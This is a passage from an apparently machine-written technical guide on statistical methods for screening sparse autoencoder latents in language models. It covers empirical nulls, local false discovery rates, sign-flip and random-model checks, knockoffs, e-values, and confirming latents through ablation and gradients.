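Efron (2007), in *Correlation and Large-Scale Simultaneous Significance Testing*, showed that correlation alone can make the null histogram this wide or this narrow, even when every null z-value is correct on its own. The effect depends on the typical size of the correlations, regardless of sign. In the BRCA data, the correlations averaged about zero but had a standard deviation of 0.153. Correlation of that size can easily widen the null to a standard deviation of 1.10, which more than doubles the number of null genes below z = −3.

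In Efron's simulation with the same amount of correlation, BH at 10% produced lists in which 9.1% of the discoveries were false on average. But the false share averaged 3% in the 5% of runs with the narrowest histograms and 29% in the 5% with the widest. A researcher can see the width by plotting the histogram, which is worth doing before trusting any list.

The HIV study shows that the method can be applied to samples as small as four against four, because it estimates the null from the features rather than the replicates. But near an lfdr of 0.2, the standard error of the estimated lfdr (on a log scale) is two to three times as large as with the standard null. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* warns that even a seemingly negligible error in the fitted null can change the results greatly, and that Efron's estimator fails in some settings. *Conformalized Multiple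 Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) replaces the fitted bell curve with the weaker assumption that errors are symmetric, but still calls dependence a formidable challenge.

Raw SAE activations also produce spikes in the middle of the histogram that no parabola fits, because a latent that fires on one of four pairs always has t = ±1, which corresponds to z = ±0.86. Pre-activations are more suitable.

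The empirical null also changes what counts as a discovery. If the property really shifts most latents slightly, the method absorbs that shift into the null and flags only latents that move more than usual. Researchers looking for special latents often want this. In one of Efron's examples, 90% of the effects were small but not exactly zero, and the rest were centred on 2.5. The lfdr from the empirical null closely matched the true probability that an effect was below 1.5, while the lfdr from the standard null was far off.

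### Modelling the shared noise

Sun and Stephens keep the effect distribution of ash and replace its noise model. Their method, cashr, describes the noise in a particular screen as the bell curve φ plus corrections built from its derivatives:

f(z) = φ(z) + ω1 φ′(z) + ω2 φ″(z)/√2 + …

The first correction shifts the curve sideways, and the second widens or narrows it. cashr uses ten corrections and estimates their sizes together with the distribution of effects. It can separate the corrections from the effects because correlation mostly changes the histogram's shoulders, where |z| is moderately large, and hardly affects the far tails. In one random split of ten liver samples, the middle of the histogram looked like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6. A true bell curve that wide would put about 43 of 10,000 genes past the Bonferroni threshold, but none passed it.

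Sun and Stephens show that correlation alone is unlikely to produce a bell-shaped null with a spread above √2, or about 1.4. As a rule of thumb, a wider null suggests real effects, a confound or badly estimated standard errors.

They compared the number of discoveries at an FDR of 10% in a leukaemia study with 72 samples and a study of mouse hearts with only two samples per group:

| Method | Leukaemia (7,128 genes) | Mouse hearts (17,191 genes) |
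|---|---|---|
| cashr | 385 | 0 |
| Empirical null (locfdr) | 282 | 0 |
| BH | 1,579 | 4,130 |
| ash | 3,346 | 17,191 |

In the mouse study, ash flagged every gene, as we would expect if it had fitted a shared error as thousands of small effects. The true effects are unknown, but the histogram was wide only in the shoulders, which suggests correlation. cashr estimated that 12% of the genes differed slightly and gave no gene an lfdr below 0.80.

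cashr doesn't need to know which features are correlated. That matters with four pairs, where even two independent features have an average squared sample correlation of one third. It does need z-values that are correct for each feature on its own, so the researcher should calculate them from limma's p-values or from conditional p-values. The simulations used five samples per group, which gives as many degrees of freedom as nine prompt pairs. With eight pairs, cashr is a reasonable second analysis. With four, it is more useful as a warning than as a source of exact lfdrs. It has no proven FDR guarantee, and Sun and Stephens say that confounding can make it unreliable.

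### Removing shared factors

Gerard and Stephens (2017), in *Empirical Bayes Shrinkage and False Discovery Rate Estimation, Allowing For Unwanted Variation*, try to estimate the shared accidents and subtract them. Applied to prompt pairs, their method, MOUTHWASH, would work as follows:

1. Compute x for each feature as usual.
2. Subtract x from each feature's differences and look for patterns across pairs that many features share. This gives an estimate of a, each feature's response to the accident.
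3. Model x as θ + a × w̄ plus noise, where w̄ is the average accident over the pairs. Estimate w̄ together with a single-peaked distribution of effects and a factor that corrects all the noise variances.
4. Compute the lfdr from the fitted model.

The third step has more unknowns than data, so it needs an extra assumption. MOUTHWASH assumes that most effects are close to zero. Other methods use control genes, which the researcher believes don't respond to the treatment. In a prompt screen, the controls would have to be latents that fire in both conditions but are unrelated to the property, and researchers rarely know of such latents in advance.

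Four pairs are too few for this method. After x is subtracted, the differences can vary in only three independent directions, and the strongest one always contains at least a third of the variation, even if it is pure noise. Removing one pattern then leaves two degrees of freedom. Eight pairs are more plausible because they leave six. Gerard and Stephens's smallest simulations had six samples in two groups, with four degrees of freedom before removing any patterns. The method also can't find a confound that is identical in every pair, because step 2 subtracts it along with x.

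Carlson's procedure limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. It allows any correlation between SAE latents without modelling it, but it relies on large-sample theory and assumes hundreds or thousands of texts.

### Contrasts between prompts of the same condition

No correction is certain to work with a handful of prompts, so the researcher should test the whole pipeline. The first check is to run it on pairs in which neither prompt has the property. In the maths example, both prompts could include a correct answer, worded differently. Any latent flagged in this check is a false discovery. A sound pipeline should estimate π0 close to 1 and, at a 10% FDR, flag any latents at all in no more than one such screen in ten.

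Gerard and Stephens split six muscle samples at random into two groups and ran ash on 10,000 genes. It estimated that only 0.77% of the genes were null and gave almost every gene an lfdr near zero. Part of the error may come from treating s as exact when it was estimated with only four degrees of freedom, but a more sophisticated pipeline improved the results only slightly. MOUTHWASH correctly found essentially no differences between the groups.

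One clean result is weak evidence because the shared error differs from draw to draw. When Sun and Stephens randomly split liver samples 10,000 times, the pooled z-values matched the standard bell curve almost perfectly, but their distribution varied enormously from split to split. A researcher should therefore run several of these screens, each with as many pairs as the real one. Reusing the four baseline prompts isn't enough, since they form only two pairs.

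Same-condition pairs can also reveal a confound such as prompt length. If the prompts in each real pair differ in length by ten tokens, the researcher can add ten irrelevant tokens to one prompt in each same-condition pair. A latent flagged in both screens probably responds to the extra length.

### Sign flips

The second check swaps the two labels within pairs and reruns the whole pipeline, so it needs no new prompts. Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of every latent's difference in that pair. If a latent is null and its differences are symmetric around zero, the flipped data are as likely as the original data. The researcher has to flip all latents together to preserve their shared errors. Zheng and colleagues did the equivalent for unpaired groups by shuffling the patient labels.

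Four pairs allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs. Reversing all four signs doesn't change |t|, so only eight patterns differ, and one of them is the original. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/8:

| Prompt pairs | Different patterns | Smallest sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 128 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 0.00098 |
| 19 | 262,144 | 0.000004 |

If only one of 16,384 features is real, it would need 19 pairs to pass BH at 10% with sign-flip p-values. Four pairs are too few to identify individual features this way, but sign flips can still reveal a faulty pipeline. If the real labels give 200 discoveries and several flipped versions give 150 or more, most of the 200 are probably false. It is less informative if the real labels give more discoveries than every flipped version, because they would produce the longest of the eight lists by chance one time in eight. Plotting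 a separate histogram for each sign-flip pattern also helps. If the centre or width changes a lot between patterns, the shared error is large, which a single merged histogram would hide.

Sign flips can't detect a confound such as length, because flipping a pair reverses the effect of length along with the effect of the property. The flipped screens therefore show no sign of the error in the real one. Sign flips also can't detect dependence between replicates, such as pairs from the same template. In the BRCA study, the real z-values had a spread of about 1.5, but shuffling the labels gave a spread of about 1, and Efron found strong correlations between some of the supposedly independent samples.

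Features with real effects cause another problem, because flipping turns their effect into apparent noise. Feature C had x = 3 and s² = 0.25, which differences of 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.5 would produce. Flipping changes the mean but not the sum of the squared differences, which is 39. The new squared standard error is

s² = (39 − 4x²)/12

If the researcher flips two of the pairs, x becomes 0.5 or −0.5 and s² rises to 3.17, nearly thirteen times its original value. Flipping one pair raises s² to 1.56 or 2.73, depending on the pair. The effect no longer contributes fully to the mean, so most of it shows up as variation between pairs.

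Flipping signs makes latents with real effects look very noisy. This hardly matters with a dozen real effects among 16,384 latents, but if hundreds of latents respond, the refitted h includes noise levels that no latent really has. The flipped screens then flag too few latents, and the check looks too reassuring. Keeping the original s² is worse. Flipping the 1.5 gives C an x of 2.25, which is 4.5 times its original standard error and would look like a discovery. It is better to recompute s² and leave the latents that passed under the real labels out of both the fit and the count.

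### Leaving out one pair

The third check repeats the analysis n times, leaving out a different pair each time. With four pairs, each rerun has only two degrees of freedom, so the list of discoveries will probably get shorter whichever pair is missing. The researcher should therefore compare the average x over all latents, the ranking, and the estimate of π0, as well as the number of discoveries.

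If one odd pair causes most of the shared error, leaving it out moves the average x back towards zero. Leaving out any other pair increases the average's distance from zero by about a third, because the odd pair then makes up a third of the data instead of a quarter. Another sign of failure is that a group of related latents, such as those for money, all drop out of the top of the ranking when one particular pair is left out.

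The researcher should then read that pair and look for a fault in the prompts. If there is one, a fair fix is to replace the pair under a rule that applies to all pairs, rerun the screen, and report both results. Deleting whichever pair gives the best-looking list would be another form of selection.

### Planting effects of known size

The first three checks can show that a pipeline flags too much, but a pipeline that never flags anything would pass them all. The fourth check also measures power. The researcher takes a same-condition contrast, picks some latents at random, and adds a known shift to their differences. Gerard and Stephens did this on gene data with 6 to 40 samples, adding effects in much the same way as Lu and Stephens.

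The planted effects should resemble those the researcher hopes to find. If the researcher expects to find a dozen latents among 16,384, planting 1,000 would make the test far too easy. Adding the same shift to every pair leaves s² unchanged, so it imitates a perfectly reliable latent. To imitate a latent that fires on 60% of prompts, the researcher can add the shift to each pair with probability 0.6.

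After many repetitions with different prompts and different planted latents, about 20% of the features with an lfdr near 0.2 should be null. If 50% are, the lfdr is far too low. The share of false discoveries in each run also matters, because the average could be 10% even if a few runs reach 30%. Gerard and Stephens call their version a best case, since a random split removes any link between the unwanted variation and the treatment. The same is true of planted effects in a prompt screen, so this test can't detect confounds.

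Latents already known to respond can serve the same purpose as planted effects. Gerard and Stephens compared men and women in 23 tissues, where genes on the sex chromosomes should rank first. Most methods ranked these genes about equally well, yet their typical estimates of π0 ranged from 0.28 to almost 1. Finding the expected latents at the top of a list therefore doesn't prove that the lfdrs are accurate.

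### Running the screen on a random model

The last check asks whether the result depends on anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis, without a correction for multiple tests, found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. If T is the score of the real model, such as the number of latents flagged, and B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

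p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies allow a p-value as low as 0.048, and a hundred allow 0.0099.

The paper applied this test to BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers were trained to predict from the model's activations whether a film review was positive. At every layer they did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. In a test of grammatical categories, only classifiers trained on the middle layers did better than those trained on the random copies. Random layers still pass on information about the words in the input, and those words are often enough to predict the answer.

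This null differs from θ = 0 because two prompts with different words produce real, repeatable differences even in a random network, so a latent there can correctly have a low lfdr. If the random copies yield as many discoveries as the trained model, the screen may have found differences in wording that need no learned computation. To separate such differences from learned computation, the researcher can keep the trained word embeddings and randomise only the later layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this with Pythia, a small language model, to test whether its activations encode the locations of places. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers lowered that figure to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

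The check takes more compute for SAE latents because an SAE trained on the real model isn't suited to the activations of a random one, so each random copy needs its own SAE. The new latents don't correspond to the old ones, so the test can compare the number of discoveries but can't give a p-value for a particular latent. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable features when they trained SAEs on randomly initialised transformers. A flagged latent could therefore still come from the wording of the prompts, even if it has a sensible description.

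## Comparing other selection methods and confirming features by intervention

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have computed lfdrs for a neural network's features while also estimating how noisy each feature is, so these checks remain untried on such a screen. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as something statisticians could still develop. Three studies have applied error control other than standard corrections such as BH to SAE latents. They test different null hypotheses, so a latent can count as a discovery in one and not in another.

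### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar looked for latents that carry information about whether a film review is positive. The data were 4,096 labelled sentences, read by the small language model Pythia-70M. Its SAE has 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active. The method, Model-X knockoffs, compares each latent with a synthetic copy called its knockoff:

1. Generate the copies without using the labels, so that they have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do.
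2. Fit a regression that predicts the label from the 512 originals and the 512 copies together.
3. For each latent, compute W, the size of the original's coefficient minus the size of the copy's.
4. Find the smallest t at which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is no greater than the target rate, and flag the latents with W ≥ t.

A copy carries no information about the label beyond what the originals carry, so a null latent is as likely to get a negative W as a positive one. The number of latents with W far below zero therefore estimates the number of false discoveries with W far above zero. At a 10% target, t was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 had a W of −0.158 or lower.

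In the knockoff method, a latent is null if it adds no information about the label given the other 511. Suppose two latents always fire together on harsh words. Both fire more on negative reviews, so θ isn't zero for either, and a screen for activation differences should flag both. But each adds nothing once the other is known, so both are null under the knockoff definition.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the method also fails to select redundant latents and those with effects too weak to detect. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative W as misleading, but null latents produce such values by chance, and the method uses those values to estimate its errors.

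Knockoffs control the FDR for any number of features, however correlated. *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance* (2026) points out that procedures based on estimated lfdrs have such guarantees only as the number of tests grows. But the knockoff guarantee requires the true joint distribution of the latents, and Enkhbayar used a normal distribution instead. The third-ranked latent was active on only 5% of the sentences, while a knockoff copy drawn from a normal distribution is practically never zero, so the two are easy to tell apart. This breaks the symmetry the method needs. The copies are also random, and Enkhbayar reports a single draw, so another draw could give a somewhat different list.

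The method is unsuitable for a handful of prompts. Enkhbayar's version needs more prompts than latents to estimate the correlations, so with four prompt pairs, or eight prompts, it can handle at most seven latents. At a 10% target, the rule in step 4 flags either at least ten latents or none, because the 1 in the numerator can be at most a tenth of the number flagged. With eight prompts, it would therefore never flag any. A researcher could estimate the correlations from unlabelled text, which is plentiful, but eight labels would still be far too few for a regression on thousands of latents.

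### Limiting the number of false discoveries

Carlson tests whether a latent fires equally often in two groups of texts, which is much closer to θ = 0. The texts came from an experiment in which 1,033 people explained why someone had joined a campaign against defunding the police. They had seen different versions of a tweet saying that the person joined either before or after reading an article on the subject.

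Carlson computes a t-statistic for each latent and then simulates the noise. Each simulation multiplies every text's deviation from the average by a random normal number. All latents share the same number for a given text, which preserves the correlations between latents. The cutoff is a value that the k-th largest |t| exceeds in only 5% of the simulations. In large samples, the chance of k or more false discoveries is then at most 5%.

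With k = 1, this procedure flagged 2 of 12,005 latents. With k = 5, it flagged 11, most of them related to articles or to defunding the police. The guarantee for the longer list allows four of the 11 (36%) to be false. The t-values that Carlson reports imply that BH at 10% would have flagged at least eight latents, though without a guarantee for arbitrary correlations.

The theory behind the cutoff assumes that k⁸ × log(pn)⁵/n approaches zero, where p is the number of latents and n the number of texts. In this study, the quantity is above 1,000 for k = 1 and above 400 million for k = 5. Such conditions tend to be much stricter than necessary, so the procedure may well work at this sample size, but the theorem doesn't show this.

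### E-values from ablations

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* tests latents by removing them (ablation). Each measurement is the difference between the model's outputs on the same prompt with and without the latent.

Khera summarises these measurements in an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the latent is null. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The researcher can therefore check the e-value after every prompt and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

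To control the FDR over m latents, Khera uses a version of BH for e-values. It flags the k latents with the largest e-values, using the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(qk). This controls the FDR under any dependence between the latents. On GPT-2, Khera tested 89 candidate latents for a role in completing sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Six passed at 5%, so each must have had an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task.

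Suppose the researcher bets only on whether removing the latent makes the right answer less likely, and removing a null latent raises that answer's probability as often as it lowers it. Each correct bet can then at most double the winnings, so reaching 297 takes at least nine prompts. A lone real latent among 89 would need at least 11 prompts, and one among 16,384 would need at least 18 even at a 10% target. Unlike matched pairs, these prompts are easy to find, because each one serves as its own control.

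Gaussian knockoffs selected no latents on the same data. This is weak evidence about which method is more powerful, because knockoffs test for information about a label, while ablations test for an effect on the output. Also, at a 5% target, the knockoff rule given above flags either no latents or at least 20, so if Khera used that rule, it could not have returned a list of six.

| Study | Question about each latent | Discoveries | Error control |
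|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar | Does it help predict the label, given the other latents? | 129 of 512 | FDR of 10%, if the model of the latents is right |
| Carlson | Does it fire more often in one group of texts? | 11 of 12,005 | at most a 5% chance of five or more false discoveries, in large samples |
| Khera | Does removing it change the output? | 6 of 89 | FDR of 5% under any dependence |

Only Carlson's question is close to the one an lfdr screen answers, but the researcher usually wants to answer Khera's in the end.

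### Real differences that don't matter

A latent can have a real activation difference because it responds to a surface feature of the prompts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that appear to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most, in standard deviations, between reasoning traces and other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text without reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of the latents became active.

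For the remaining latents, a language model wrote other texts that activated them without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No latent met all of Ma and colleagues' criteria for representing reasoning. The criteria are strict, and they classified each latent by its strongest response to any of several ways of inserting tokens, which raises the share that looks sensitive. But a latent that detects the word "wait" does respond differently to text with and without reasoning. A low lfdr for it would therefore be correct, and better noise estimates would not screen it out.

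Even a latent that tracks the right property may have little influence on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens it is expected to promote, and the output score measures how well those promoted tokens match the model's output under steering. Latents with high output scores steer the model well, while those with high input scores are relatively ineffective, even when they seem relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several methods and tasks, that picking the latents with the top statistical scores is not the best selection method for steering.

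The same gap appears with probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier experiments that removed the information a probe had found and then measured the model's behaviour. The probe's performance didn't reliably indicate how much the model's task depended on that information.

### What activations can't reveal about interventions

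Guo and colleagues prove that this limit is general. If two activations are equal on every prompt and the output depends only on the second, the first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output. Data from ordinary prompts can't show which activation the model uses, because the two never differ on those prompts.

If the prompts' activations never vary in the direction an intervention moves them, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and sign. No score computed from activations and outputs alone can then determine the effect, including differences in means, correlations and probe coefficients. The proof assumes only that the model's response is reasonably smooth, so stronger assumptions about the response could narrow the range of possible effects.

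The limit matters most with few prompts. Eight prompts vary in at most seven independent directions, while a model such as Qwen3-8B has 4,096 activations at each token. Guo and colleagues used groups of at most eleven prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which those prompts varied.

Researchers who have the model itself can get the missing information from its gradient, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in each activation. If F is the output, H the activations and Δ the change that the intervention makes, then the approximate effect is

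α = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

The dot product multiplies each activation change by the corresponding gradient and sums the results. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, which works for every latent in the dictionary.

In one example, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. A statistical measure of importance selected 39 latents for this task. Removing the latent it ranked first raised the probability only to 35.3%. Removing the latent it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required a case favourable to gradients, so it does not show how often a latent's statistical rank is a poor guide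 to the effect of removing it.

Their main experiment addresses that, with four models and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. When removing a single latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of that effect 91–97% of the time, depending on the model. A linear probe predicted the sign correctly only 17–35% of the time.

The probe's figure is below the 50% expected from guessing because this probe reads only the last token of the prompt. If a latent fires only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts no effect, which Guo and colleagues count as a miss. Probes that average over all tokens mostly avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases.

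Gradients describe small changes, so they are less reliable for strong steering. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the largest predicted effect also had the largest measured effect. The same latent ranked first on both in all 28 combinations for small steps, but in only 16 when the step was as large as the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, this happened in only five combinations, barely more than the three or so expected by chance.

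Differences in means are still a useful starting point. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten latents per task, either by gradient or by difference in means, and removed them together on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects in 24 of the 28 combinations, but on the smaller Gemma model the two methods did about equally well on average.

The screen could also use the gradient. For each prompt, a researcher could multiply a latent's activation by the gradient along the latent's direction, then compute x and s² from these products instead of from activation differences. The lfdr would then be the probability that the latent's average influence on the output is zero. This is untested, and the products would contain as many zeros as the activations do.

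### Why the screen exaggerates its winners

Before intervening on a shortlist, the researcher should measure it again on new prompts. Latents with a large x tend to be those whose noise pushed x away from zero. If all 16,384 latents in a dictionary were null with a standard error of 1, the largest |x| would typically be about 4.1, but that latent's x would average zero on new prompts.

Real effects shrink too. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) describes shrinkage, following the statistician Stephen Stigler, as an attempt to predict the true effects from the observed ones by regression. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with variance τ², and the noise has variance 1, the best prediction of θ is

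x × τ²/(1 + τ²)

When effects and noise have the same variance, the expected true effect is half the observed one.

The three features from the earlier example show how much the exaggeration can vary. With real effects of ±3 and the same two noise levels, averaging over the possible values of θ gives:

| Feature | x on the screening prompts | Average x expected on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.08 |
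| B | 3 | 2.2 |
| C | 3 | 2.8 |

Feature A's standard error would also change. Its s² was 0.01, but its expected s² on fresh prompts is 0.74, because its true variance must be either 0.25 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 is about 0.66 after taking x = 1.5 into account.

The fitted model already accounts for this exaggeration when it computes the expected effects. But their accuracy depends on how well the distributions of effects and noise were estimated, which can be tested on new prompts.

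A latent's description can also score well by chance. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) discusses a score that divides how often a token appears when the latent fires by how often it appears overall. If a latent fires on every occurrence of a rare token, the score depends only on how rarely the latent fires, so a latent that fired once gets the highest possible score. The study therefore used one part of the data to choose each latent's concept and another to test it.

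### Re-measuring the shortlist

The researcher first screens the dictionary by lfdr to shortlist features, then uses fresh prompts to remeasure their activation differences and, after that, to intervene on them.

The fresh pairs have to be additional ones, because splitting four pairs into two and two would leave one degree of freedom in each half. They should also use new templates and topics, so that a chance difference that affected many latents in the first set, such as extra mentions of money, doesn't recur. Even then, a confound such as prompt length will replicate.

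This stage needs no model of effects or noise because there are now few tests. Suppose the shortlist has 20 latents and only one has a real effect. The screen already gives a predicted sign for each effect, so a one-sided test is enough, and BH at 10% requires p ≤ 0.1/20 = 0.005.

| Prompt pairs | \|t\| needed among 16,384 latents | t needed among 20 on fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 71 | 5.8 |
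| 8 | about 12 | 3.5 |
| 16 | about 6.8 | 2.9 |

A sign-flip test is safer than a t-test for latents that are often inactive. If a latent fires in k of the fresh pairs, and only on the prompt with the property, its one-sided p-value is 1/2ᵏ. Eight such pairs give 0.004, which is low enough, and pairs where the latent doesn't fire don't change the p-value.

The fresh prompts also test the lfdrs. If the 20 latents have an average lfdr of 10%, about 18 should be real and two null. Nearly all the real ones should keep the sign they had in the screen, and a null latent keeps its sign half the time, so about 19 of the 20 should keep their sign. If only 15 did, that would suggest that about half of the list is null. This check is rough because latents that share errors can change sign together.

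Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, followed a similar plan with much more data. They used an SAE to find properties of text that predict clicks on headlines, restaurant ratings and the party of congressional speakers. They selected latents on training texts, had a language model describe each one, and tested the descriptions on thousands of held-out texts. Of 60 descriptions, 45 were significant. The other 15 are not necessarily false discoveries, because a poor description can fail the test even if its latent is a good predictor.

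### Intervening on the confirmed latents

The researcher should choose the outcome before intervening. In the maths example, the outcome could be the probability that the model endorses the user's wrong answer. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the latent, and steering tests whether activating the latent can produce it.

The details of an ablation affect its result. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* first erased everything along a latent's direction and later switched to subtracting only the latent's own contribution (its strength times its direction). Erasing everything along the direction also removes part of what other latents contribute. Guo and colleagues removed the latent at every token after the first and did not change the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

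Removing any active latent may change the output a little, so the effect of removing a shortlisted latent needs a baseline. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* matches each latent with three control latents that have similar average activation. If removing a shortlisted latent has no more effect than removing its controls, the latent probably has no special role in the behaviour.

*Look Before You Steer* combines a screen with an intervention on a larger scale. It takes the 300 latents with the largest contrast, steers with each one on held-out prompts, and adds up the changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It drops latents whose total is below 0.01. Of the latents tested further at a late layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 46% did not reach the required effect even at the strongest steering tested, compared with 2.7% at a middle layer.

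Researchers often look at early results and then add prompts or search for counterexamples. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides intervals for intervention effects that stay valid when researchers check results repeatedly and use them to choose later tests. For a shortlist, Khera's e-values allow similar flexibility while controlling the FDR.

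A latent that passes on fresh prompts but fails the intervention can still help detect the property. The failure doesn't prove that the latent has no role, because another latent may do the same job when the first is removed. Removing several related latents together can reveal such a backup, but their individual effects don't always sum to the combined effect. When Guo and colleagues removed ten latents at once on a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed gradient predictions implied that "Italian" would become more likely, but its probability fell from 62% to 59%.
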